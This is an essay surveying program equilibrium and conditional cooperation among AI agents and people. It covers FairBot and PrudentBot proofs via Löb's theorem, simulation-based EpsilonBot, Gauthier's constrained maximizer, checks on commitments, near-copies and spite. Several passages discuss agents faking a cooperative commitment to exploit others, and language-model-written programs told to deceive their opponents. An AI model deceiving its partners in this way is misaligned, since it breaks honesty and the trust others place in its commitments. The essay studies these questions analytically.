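In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives two examples of small differences that break the test. One programmer might leave an extra space, or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". These two rules express the same policy, but an agent following one would defect against an agent following the other.

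LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the inventors wrote their programs differently, Howard in BASIC and McAfee as a formula in recursion theory. Given a suitable interpreter, the two programs would have defected against each other. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer expect the same between communities that each write their own version. Even if all agents adopt the commitment, splitting evenly among ten wordings means each agent meets a match one time in ten, which lowers its expected payoff from 3 to 1.2.

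An obvious repair is to have the program cooperate with any program whose text is on a list. Two programs can't list each other by quoting each other's full text, since each would have to be longer than the other, but a version of the recursion theorem lets them refer to each other. Barasz and colleagues still call the result brittle and opaque. The programmer has to foresee every partner and include only programs that would cooperate in return.

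Another repair is to ignore irrelevant differences between programs. The economist Nakayama defines a "kinship-recognizing program" that cooperates with a whole class of similar programs, and uses a recursion theorem to prove that such programs exist. A fixed procedure must be able to decide which programs count as kin. For example, it could check whether two programs are identical after removing spaces and comments. Kinship can't be defined as behaving the same way, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

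Even a perfect test of that kind would not reconcile Oesterheld's two sentences. Filan noticed in the interview that the two programs behave differently, because each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. Both programmers had the same intention, but how a text comparison behaves depends on the text it contains.

A third possibility is to compare only the line that contains the commitment, since agents with different work to do will differ in the rest of their code. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds under AI management, each with code specific to its own causes. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of their own town at 3. They would both do better if both gave to global warming, but their full programs will never match.

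Comparing a single line is not enough, because a program can contain the line and ignore it. Filan described a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a string standing for "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, from around 2014, in which he thought the winner had contained similar words and defected anyway. An agent shares the commitment only if it has the line and the line controls what it does. To check that the line controls another program, an agent needs some way to establish what that program will do.

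### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, tries to prove that its opponent will cooperate:

```
FairBot(other):
    search for a proof that other(my_own_text) cooperates
    if there is one:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

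Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like the circularity that made "I will cooperate if and only if you do" useless. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □X mean "there is a proof of X". By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "□X implies X", then it also proves X.

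By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove the condition "□X implies X" only if it can also prove X, even though we expect any statement that has a proof to be true. The theorem's proof uses quining to build a sentence Y that means "if Y has a proof, then X".

1. Suppose Y has a proof. Then there is a proof of "□Y implies X", because that is what Y means. There is also a proof of □Y, because Peano arithmetic can confirm any proof that exists. Together these give a proof of X. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "□Y implies □X".
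2. By assumption, it also proves "□X implies X". It therefore proves "□Y implies X".
3. That statement is equivalent to Y, so it has now proved Y, and it can confirm that it has, which gives □Y.
4. From □Y and "□Y implies X", it proves X.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, □A implies B, and □B implies A. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, and "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional from the programs' texts, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "A and B". Both searches therefore find a proof, and each player gets 3.

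*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that a pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, because the two cooperate, as just shown, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. If you submit a program that defects against FairBot, there is no proof that it cooperates, so FairBot defects and you get 1 instead of 3.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because each acts on a proof of cooperation. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds more generous, but it can't cooperate with a copy of itself. If a proof exists that both copies defect, both do defect. Löb's theorem then supplies that proof, and each gets 1.

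Real programs can't search for ever, so Duclaux and colleagues study a version that looks only at proofs up to some length *k* and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. Their cooperation doesn't require an endless chain of proofs about proofs, which would never fit within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues specify the proof system in full and have formalised the theory in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The searches may still take far too long to be practical, as Barasz and colleagues acknowledge even for the limited versions.

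FairBot almost completely solves the problem of wording. The LessWrong post *Loebian cooperation version 2* describes the aim as cooperating with any sufficiently similar implementation, whatever its coding style or comments. A FairBot in BASIC would cooperate with one written as a formula in recursion theory. The two can use different axioms, as long as their proof systems can both prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument.

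### Unconditional cooperators

FairBot departs from the shared commitment by cooperating with agents that cooperate with everybody. The commitment requires defecting against anyone who doesn't share it, and these agents don't share it. CliqueBot defects against such an agent and gets 5, while FairBot easily proves that the agent will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gets 3.

Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw. Their example is a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than go out and infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks they owe it to the virus to go out and infect their friends. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour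 and mutate accordingly. Cooperating makes sense with an opponent whose act depends on yours, which an unconditional cooperator's does not.

Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

```
PrudentBot(other):
    if Peano arithmetic proves that other(my_own_text) cooperates
       and a stronger system proves that other(DefectBot) defects:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
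```

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot passes because it can't prove that DefectBot will cooperate, and so it defects.

The second test needs a stronger system because Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency, as Gödel showed. FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists would also prove that the system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. For this test, PrudentBot therefore uses Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it used plain Peano arithmetic for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

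Barasz and colleagues consider programs that decide solely by what they can prove about the opponent's act towards them. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. An unconditional cooperator also provably cooperates, so the program can prove the same thing about both opponents and must treat them alike. To tell them apart, it has to check how each would act towards a third program.

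The table shows your average payoff when you submit the program on the left and your opponent submits the one at the top. CooperateBot always cooperates.

| You submit | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
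| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program in every column except CliqueBot's. Only CliqueBot can get 3 there, and better reasoning behind a commitment can't change that. For an agent that may meet anyone besides its exact copy, PrudentBot's condition is the better way to write "everyone who shares this commitment", provided that the agent has enough computing power for the proofs.

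No program is best against every possible opponent, because someone could always submit a program that cooperates with everybody except users of yours. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 3 against TrollBot, and PrudentBot scores 1. They don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they couldn't find a satisfactory definition of "optimal" that excluded such opponents. For the same reason, adopting the shared commitment is weakly dominant only when the alternatives are adopting it and defecting. A player who may meet a FairBot does worse by submitting CliqueBot than FairBot.

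### Running the other program

An agent could also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's program. If two programs both try this, each starts a run of the other, which starts a run of the first, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, prevents this with a small chance of cooperating outright:

```
EpsilonBot(other):
    with probability ε:
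        cooperate
    otherwise:
        do what other(my_own_text) does
```

When two EpsilonBots play each other, each run in the chain of simulations has probability ε of ending it, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it simulated, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares EpsilonBot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. EpsilonBot instead copies the opponent's move in a simulation.

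Opponents can exploit the outright cooperation. A program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4ε on average. Cooperating would get it 3, so defecting is better only if ε is above one half.

An opponent that defects only some of the time can do better against EpsilonBot than one that always defects. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *x*. EpsilonBot copies an act from a separate simulated run, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*, independently of what the opponent does in the real game. The opponent's average payoff is then 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*x* − (1 − ε)*x*². At ε = 1/2, cooperating half the time averages 3.125, compared with 3 for full cooperation. Full cooperation is a best reply to EpsilonBot only if ε is at most one third, or at most one half if opponents can't randomise.

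In practice ε would be much smaller. EpsilonBot gets 1 − ε against an unconditional defector, so a smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chains longer. Conitzer and Oesterheld use 1 percent, which means a loss of 0.01 against a defector and an average of 100 runs when two of these programs meet. The LessWrong post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times as one of the method's weaknesses.

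EpsilonBot treats two programs the same way if they behave alike, even if their code differs. Cooper and colleagues consider programs of this type more practical than those that search for proofs, but add that Oesterheld's original method doesn't work for games in general. Like FairBot, EpsilonBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so it would need a further test to implement "and defect otherwise".

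Tournaments suggest that simulating an opponent's program is also easier to get right than analysing its text. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs had access to each other's source code, analysing that code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a successor tournament gave every program a safe way to simulate its opponent.

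Language models offer a less exact way to judge a program by its behaviour. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6 percent of the original programs, and for 84.2 percent after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. A test that compares text would not have matched any of the scrambled programs to its original. However, this question was easier than the one a committed agent faces, because the opponent always cooperated and never read anyone's code.

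Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs for each other to read, with the payoffs used here, and rewrite them over ten rounds. Models told to deceive made the most attempts to exploit their opponents but did not substantially outperform them. This is weak evidence about the shared commitment, because each program played ten moves of the prisoner's dilemma at a time. A program could discourage defection by retaliating on the next move, without any commitment that depended on the other program's code.

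### Too many possible commitments

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are only two of the possible equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that describes all the payoffs players can get in equilibrium. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because you can guarantee yourself at least 1 by defecting, and the other player can stop you from getting more by defecting too. Tennenholtz showed that if a pair of strategies, randomised or not, gives each player at least their threat point, then some program equilibrium gives the same payoffs.

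The proof extends CliqueBot. Both players submit the same text, which specifies an act for player 1 and an act for player 2. Each program checks whether the other player's text matches its own. If it does, the program carries out the act for its own player number. Otherwise, it punishes the other player by holding that player to their threat point.

For example, the text might have player 1 cooperate half the time and player 2 always cooperate. Player 1 then averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 accepts this because any other program would get at most 1. Player 2 would accept any arrangement in which player 1 cooperates with a probability of at least one third.

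Under the lopsided commitment, the original defects and the copy cooperates. This gives the copy 0, which is below its threat point, since it can get at least 1 by defecting. An agent can impose this commitment on Monday, before the copying, by writing both programs itself, but a copy that can choose its own program will refuse it. Visible commitments that the instances adopt for themselves therefore protect the copy from this outcome, though they still allow unequal terms such as 4 and 1.5.

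*A commitment folk theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, proves a similar result for conditional commitments between two players, whether or not the commitments are programs. Each player chooses a commitment device, which selects an act based on the device the other player has chosen. This avoids the circularity of "I will cooperate if and only if you do", because the devices and their responses are fixed before anyone chooses, and no response depends on the other player's act. Players may also play the original game without committing.

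These theorems make it harder to say which commitment an agent should adopt. Suppose player 1 writes the text that gives it a payoff of 4, and player 2 writes the mirror image, which gives player 2 the 4. Each sees that the other's text doesn't match its own and defects, so both get 1. Mutual cooperation is the natural compromise in a symmetrical game, and copies that can't tell which player they are will write the same text anyway. But copies that know their player numbers have different inputs, and each has a reason to write the version that favours itself.

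FairBot and PrudentBot don't remove this difficulty. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, programs modelled on them turn the game into a coordination or bargaining problem without showing how to solve it. The charitable funds would face this problem if they also had to agree on how much each should give. The 2013 commenter's sentence works as well as it does partly because the prisoner's dilemma has only one act called "cooperate".

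## Checking that the other agent shares the commitment

FairBot and PrudentBot read the other program's entire code before they act. People, companies and most AI systems have to judge each other on partial evidence, such as past behaviour or public promises. Two such agents may both hold the shared commitment and still defect, because neither can tell that the other holds it. An agent may also cooperate with one that only appears to hold the commitment.

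### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

The philosopher David Gauthier took up this problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which distinguishes two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that best serves its own interests. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with anyone similarly disposed, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would. The constrained maximizer's disposition is close to the shared commitment, though Gauthier was writing about people.

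*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) explains that Gauthier defends joint strategies for situations in which no outcome is both an equilibrium and optimal. He starts from the "Foole" in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever breaking it benefits him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar case from Hume. Your corn is ripe today and your neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, and each of you needs the other's help. Once your neighbour has helped you, you gain nothing by helping in return. Your neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and you both lose your harvests. Two constrained maximizers would save both harvests, but only if the first to help could tell in advance whether the other would return the help.

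If agents were transparent, meaning that others could see their intentions completely, you could easily tell whether another agent shares your commitment. Nobody thinks people are like that, so Gauthier assumes only that they are "translucent". *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) defines this as having a reasonably good chance of identifying how another agent makes decisions. Gauthier also assumes that people can change their own way of making decisions. Others are then more likely to take you for a constrained maximizer if you are one, and they cooperate only with people they take for constrained maximizers, so becoming one gives you more opportunities to cooperate. Whether it is then rational to act on that disposition is a separate question.

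### How reliable the check must be

Whether the extra opportunities are worth having depends on how often the check goes wrong. Let *r* be the share of committed agents in the population. Let *m* be the chance that two committed agents recognise each other, and assume for now that both defect if they don't. Let *e* be the chance that a committed agent mistakes an uncommitted agent for a committed one.

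With the usual payoffs, a committed agent that meets another committed agent gets 3 if they recognise each other, which happens with probability *m*, and 1 if they don't, so its expected payoff is 1 + 2*m*. When it meets an uncommitted agent, it gets 0 if it is fooled, which happens with probability *e*, and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1 − *e*. If a fraction *r* of the population is committed, its overall expected payoff is 1 + 2*rm* − (1 − *r*)*e*.

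An uncommitted agent always defects. It gets 5 from a committed agent that it fools and 1 from any other agent, so its expected payoff is 1 + 4*re*. Committing gives a higher expected payoff when *m*/*e* is greater than (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*).

| Share of committed agents (*r*) | *m*/*e* must exceed | Largest tolerable *e* if *m* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.14 |
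| 0.01 | 51.5 | 0.017 |

Even if everyone else is committed, an agent benefits from committing only if it becomes more than twice as likely to be trusted as an uncommitted agent. Mutual recognition raises a committed agent's payoff by 2, from 1 to 3, while fooling a committed agent raises the deceiver's payoff by 4, from 1 to 5. The requirement becomes much stricter when committed agents are rare, because they then meet many more agents who could fool them than agents they could cooperate with.

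In the program game, when agents could adopt the commitment freely, it spread from any starting share above zero. With errors, if *m*/*e* is 5, for example, an agent gains by committing only when more than one agent in seven is already committed. Below that share, committed agents do worse than the rest, so their numbers would probably fall.

The same thing happens when two agents are each deciding whether to adopt a visible commitment. Here are their expected payoffs when *m* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.2.

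| | Other adopts | Other doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **You adopt** | 2.8, 2.8 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| **You don't adopt** | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

If the agents could read each other perfectly, you could adopt the commitment without risk. When reading is imperfect, you lose 0.2 if only you adopt it, so adopting is worthwhile only if you think the probability that the other agent will adopt is above one in six. The other agent has to make the same judgment about you.

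Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, criticizes Gauthier on related grounds, arguing that constrained maximization may be rational only for a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. The threshold above does assume that *r* stays fixed while you choose. If the others are choosing too, *r* depends on what they expect, and both universal commitment and universal defection can be stable. Gauthier's argument gives you a reason to commit if enough others already have, but it can't show that rational agents would form such a group.

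Franssen also improves the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, in which one committed agent recognises another and cooperates, but the other fails to recognise it and defects. If each recognises the other independently with probability *s*, they average 1 + 3*s* − *s*². At *s* = 0.9 that is 2.89. They would average only 2.8 if they recognised each other 90 percent of the time and both defected otherwise. Accidental exploitation hurts the victim, but with these payoffs the pair shares 5 units when it happens and only 2 when both defect. Independent mistakes between committed agents therefore do less damage than one might expect, and the main problem is mistakes about uncommitted agents.

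### Checking whom the other agent would cooperate with

Koons argues that a check should cover more than whether the other agent will cooperate with you, because agents that cooperate too readily can undermine a group of careful ones.

Koons takes an objection to Gauthier about fair shares from Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman. Some agents accept only fair deals, while others accept any deal that leaves them better off than no deal. The second group can still trade with people who demand most of the gains, and they also benefit from the first group's refusals, which discourage such demands. Koons shows that this creates a new prisoner's dilemma. In his simplest matrix, two agents get 2 each if both insist on fairness and 1 each if neither does. If only one insists, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 3.

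Koons's remedy is a disposition to join a scheme only if it gives you at least a fair share and everyone else in it has this same disposition. Apart from the fairness clause, this is nearly what the LessWrong commenter proposed 19 years later. Koons shows that the circularity is harmless by building the disposition in levels. An agent at level 0 insists on a fair share. At level 1 it also deals only with agents that have the level 0 disposition, at level 2 only with those that have the level 1 disposition, and so on. An agent has the full disposition if it meets the condition at every level. The payoffs for the two agents then change to 3 each if both have the disposition and 2 each if neither does. If only one has it, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 1, so when both have it, neither gains by dropping it alone.

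Unconditional cooperators cause the same trouble in the prisoner's dilemma. In a population of FairBots, they get 3 from everyone without having to check the other agent. If they become common, defectors can exploit them. The shared commitment prevents this because committed agents defect against unconditional cooperators, who then get 0. This is a better reason to include "and defect otherwise" than the extra 2 units a committed agent gains by exploiting an unconditional cooperator.

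As Koons admits, strictness prevents agents with the full disposition from cooperating with those at level 0 or 1. It also makes the check harder. A program that compares texts can check every level at once, but a person would have to judge whom a stranger cooperates with, whom those people cooperate with, and so on. Each further judgment is likely to lower *m*.

### Faking the commitment

Parfit (2001) points out that it would be best only to appear to have the disposition Gauthier recommends, because you would then win other people's cooperation without having to return it. Gauthier answers that a disposition is hard to fake when people are translucent, but this depends on how much effort goes into faking it.

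A committed agent facing another committed agent gains 2 by showing that it is committed, while an uncommitted agent gains 4 by passing for committed. The committed agent therefore has a reason to make its decision procedure easy to read, but the uncommitted agent has an even stronger reason to make its own look easy to read. If giving a sign of trustworthiness lowers both agents' payoffs by the same amount, the uncommitted agent will give it whenever the committed one would. A sign that is sure to win trust can separate the two only if giving it lowers a committed agent's payoff by less than 2 and an uncommitted agent's by more than 4.

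Your check must also depend on what the other agent will actually do. Suppose you can't follow parts of its reasoning, but you estimate that it is probably committed and cooperate on those odds. If you would have made the same estimate about a competent deceiver, the other agent can defect without losing your cooperation, however low you think the risk is.

An agent could pass this check without lying, by showing you a sincere intention to cooperate and then reconsidering later. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks why anyone should expect a transparent player to carry out a visible intention when it would gain by ignoring it. It suggests that transparent agents may do better if they can form irrevocable "action protocols". You therefore have to check both that the other agent has made a commitment and that it can't undo it.

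*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes detection and deceit as competing in an evolutionary arms race. Both sides may end up investing just to stay level, but either could also gain an advantage. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that agents should invest more in scrutiny when they stand to lose more from meeting cheats. By the same reasoning, they should invest more in manipulation when they stand to gain more from cheating. Scrutiny and manipulation may also rise and fall in turn. When almost everyone is committed, careful checking seems a waste, but if agents stop checking, faking becomes profitable again.

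This limits what one can conclude from tests without deceivers. The best language model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test judged 87.6 percent of programs correctly. If committed agents judged both kinds of opponent that accurately, and their mistakes were independent, an agent would do better by committing once about 8 percent of the population had committed. But nobody had written those programs to mislead the model about whether they would cooperate.

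### Whether dispositions are visible at all

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, thinks Gauthier's assumption is false. He says game theorists call it the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, the belief that people can reliably signal their strategic dispositions through involuntary facial expressions or in some other way. He finds it in both Gauthier and Frank, and notes that Darwin had considered it at length and rejected it. Binmore argues against it by pointing to the innumerable newspaper accounts of successful deceit, without repeating the theoretical reasons.

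These accounts show that *e* is above zero, which rules out full transparency. They don't show that *m*/*e* is too low for translucent agents, and newspapers are a poor guide to that ratio because they rarely report kept promises. But Gauthier needs a ratio above 2 even in the most favourable population, and the fact that people can often read each other doesn't establish that it is that high.

Binmore's experimental evidence doesn't refute Gauthier. Binmore reports that slightly more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, but that about 90 percent end up contributing nothing in public goods experiments. He explains the early cooperation as a habit from everyday life, where people meet repeatedly and can punish defectors. But a constrained maximizer who couldn't identify the other players' dispositions would also learn to defect. The results do suggest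 that *r* may be low among experienced players, and at *r* = 0.1 the required ratio is 6.5.

Capraro and Halpern (2016) develop a more modest kind of translucency, in which a player only has to believe that the other player may notice if he switches strategies, for example by sensing his guilt. The players' characters need not be visible. Suppose you are sure that the other player intends to cooperate, but you think she would notice a switch to defection with probability *v* and defect in response. Defecting is then worth 5 − 4*v* and cooperating is worth 3, so you should cooperate if *v* is above one half. If you think there is only a 50 percent chance that she intends to cooperate, *v* must be above three quarters.

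A CDT agent can accept this reasoning because its change of plan causes the other player's response. But the other player must notice the change before she acts, which could happen if the players are face to face but not if they are in separate rooms.

Binmore's objection also concerns people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent because they sometimes have to deliberate in public. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the donors to a charitable fund might insist on open-source software. They also discuss how agents could make themselves easier to check by giving up options one step at a time. As in nuclear disarmament, each side verifies that the other has taken its latest step before taking its own next one, so that neither gives up most of its options while the other gives up none. AI systems might do this by taking turns to commit to lines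 of code that rule out particular strategies. The schedule must never give either side a reason to stop, and finding out whether a successful schedule exists can be computationally very hard.

### Exact copies and near-copies

Most of these difficulties disappear if you know that the other agent is your exact copy. If you hold the commitment, so does your copy, and it can't be faking unless you are. You know this from how the copy came to exist, without having to read its face or its code, so Binmore's objection doesn't apply. Accidental exploitation isn't a concern either, because identical programs with identical inputs make the same mistakes.

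The remaining doubt is whether the other agent is a copy. If no test can tell your copy from an impostor that always defects, the shared commitment is no better than a commitment to always cooperate. Committing on Monday is then worthwhile only if the chance of meeting the impostor is below two thirds.

Near-copies bring back the other problems. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect AI systems to meet them often, for instance when different people use versions of the same software agent to act for them. Each owner could raise their own payoff from 3 to 5 by editing one line, if the other version didn't notice. An update might also remove the commitment by accident. An exact comparison of the programs' text would catch these changes but would also reject harmless updates, while a looser test would accept some near-copies that have lost the commitment.

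An agent that commits before the copying can tolerate a much worse test than one that decides afterwards. Suppose *m* is 0.9, *e* is 0.5, and there is a 10 percent chance that the other instance has lost the commitment and will defect. An instance that keeps the commitment expects 2.57. If the agent had never committed, both instances would defect and get 1, so it should commit on Monday. An instance choosing only for itself on Thursday would refuse to commit, because it could expect 2.8 by exploiting a partner that is probably committed. The agent on Monday can't expect that 2.8, because any decision not to commit applies to both instances.

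Near-copies could also condition their cooperation on how similar they are. Oesterheld and co-authors studied this idea in 2023, in a setting where agents see only a single number measuring their similarity. Suppose two agents see the same number and each cooperates if it is high enough. Let *m* now be the chance that the number is high enough when both follow this policy, and *e* the chance that it is high enough when one of them has switched to always defecting. Following the policy is worth 1 + 2*m* and switching is worth 1 + 4*e*, so neither gains by switching if *m* is at least twice *e*, the same ratio that Gauthier's agents need when everyone else is committed.

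Whether a similarity score can reach that ratio depends on what it measures. If it counts matching lines of code, an agent that has changed only its final instruction from "cooperate" to "defect" will look almost identical to the original. The score must heavily weight the few differences that affect how the agent acts in this game, which are the ones a deceiver will try to hide.

High similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work showing that softmax Q-learning, a common type of learning algorithm, produces agents that behave more like CDT agents, while other methods produce behaviour more like EDT. Two nearly identical CDT-like agents may both defect, even if they measure their similarity accurately, unless their training or code has already committed them to cooperate.

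## Partners who would use their gains to harm you

You may regret cooperating with a partner who holds the shared commitment, passes every check and cooperates as promised, if she then uses her gains to harm you. In a footnote to the word "cooperate", the 2013 commenter made an exception for anyone who intends to use her gains to do you as much damage as she can. The commenter thought this exception would apply under any decision theory but did not say how to write it into the commitment, which currently requires you to cooperate with such a partner.

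### Resources and final utility

The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 have so far been utilities, which already include any harm you suffer later. The footnote matters only if the numbers measure something narrower, such as money.

The usual stories encourage this confusion by stating payoffs in dollars or years in prison. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) considers a prisoner who goes free by leaving the other with a 20-year sentence. This outcome minimizes his years in prison but may not maximize his utility, for example if the other prisoner has friends who will come looking for him. If it doesn't, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

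Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) describes a case in which the payoffs are close to final utilities. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and to make the cure, humanity must work with an agent from another universe that wants only more paperclips there. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the agent gains two paperclips. If both defect, one billion live and it gains one. If only one side defects, that side gets three billion lives or three paperclips, and the other gets nothing. Yudkowsky argues that people hearing the standard story can't help caring a little about the other prisoner, so they don't really want to betray one who stays silent, whereas they don't care whether the agent gets its paperclips.

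In the comments on the post, the economist Robin Hanson replied that the payoffs should already include any such concern for the other player. Yudkowsky didn't dispute this, but argued that students won't absorb it from an example about prison sentences.

The footnote doesn't apply to the paperclip agent. Its goal is worthless by human standards, but paperclips in another universe don't harm humanity, and both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Whether to make an exception should therefore depend on how much you lose when your partner gains, not on whether you find her values alien or pointless.

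### The harm rate

Suppose the numbers now measure resources. The harm rate, *h*, is the loss you suffer for each unit your partner gets and uses against you. If she uses all her resources against you, your final utility is your resources minus *h* times hers.

| Outcome | Resources (you, her) | Your final utility | At *h* = 0.5 | At *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 − 3*h* | 1.5 | −3 |
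| You cooperate, she defects | 0, 5 | −5*h* | −2.5 | −10 |
| You defect, she cooperates | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 − *h* | 0.5 | −1 |

Mutual cooperation is better for you than mutual defection only if *h* is below 1. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gives each of you two more units, but her gain lowers your payoff by 2*h*. At *h* = 0.5, you still rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, though mutual cooperation gains you only 1 instead of 2. At *h* = 2, mutual cooperation leaves you 2 worse off than mutual defection. Defecting is also better for you whatever she does, so you no longer face a dilemma.

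The partner still prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If she values each unit of harm at *s*, mutual cooperation is worth 3*s* to her and mutual defection is worth *s*. She may therefore have made the shared commitment sincerely.

You may know that some committed partners are harmful without knowing which. If a share *d* of them are, cooperating with all of them gives an average of 3 − 3*dh*, while mutual defection gives 1 − *dh*. Cooperating is better if *dh* is below 1, which means fewer than half of them are harmful at *h* = 2, or fewer than one in ten at *h* = 10.

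Even a harm rate below 1 makes cooperation harder to justify when the other agent isn't an exact copy. Without this harm, an EDT agent cooperates if the other player's act matches its own more than 71 percent of the time. With it, the threshold is 5(1 + *h*)/(7 + 3*h*), which is about 88 percent at *h* = 0.5 and 100 percent at *h* = 1. If everyone else is committed, Gauthier's committed agents must recognise each other twice as often as they mistake an uncommitted agent for a committed one when *h* is zero, but 4.5 times as often when *h* is 0.5. For both kinds of agent, the harm makes mutual cooperation worth less, while exploiting a partner still gets you 5, because she gains nothing to use against you. The EDT agent also loses more if its partner exploits it.

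Even an exact copy can use its gains to harm you. Suppose two rival countries will each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy will spend its gains on arms against the other. Each unit one copy gains reduces the other's utility by *h*, so their combined utility is their combined resources multiplied by 1 − *h*. If the agent cares equally about both copies, it wants them to have as much as possible when *h* is below 1 and as little as possible when *h* is above 1. When *h* is above 1, it should not install the shared commitment in its original form.

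### Spite as a preference

Game theorists use a matrix of the same form to describe what players want. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) uses Morgan and Steiglitz's "degree of spite", β, which lies between 0 and 1. A spiteful player values an outcome at its own payoff minus β times the other player's. The biologist W. D. Hamilton used "spite" to mean a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more.

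Two players with the same β below 1 still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. At β = 1, each cares only about the difference between their payoffs, so both outcomes are equally good to them. The harm rate can exceed 1 because it measures damage, and an act of sabotage that takes little effort can destroy something of great value.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, defines spite as an intrinsic preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. It argues that spite can make the losses from conflict seem smaller and winning more rewarding. The payoffs used here show both effects. Moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection loses a spiteful player (β = 0.5) 1 and a selfish player 2. Exploiting a cooperator gains the spiteful player 3.5 over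 mutual cooperation, and the selfish player only 2. The paper adds that spite doesn't by definition raise the expected losses from conflict.

### Defining cooperation by its results

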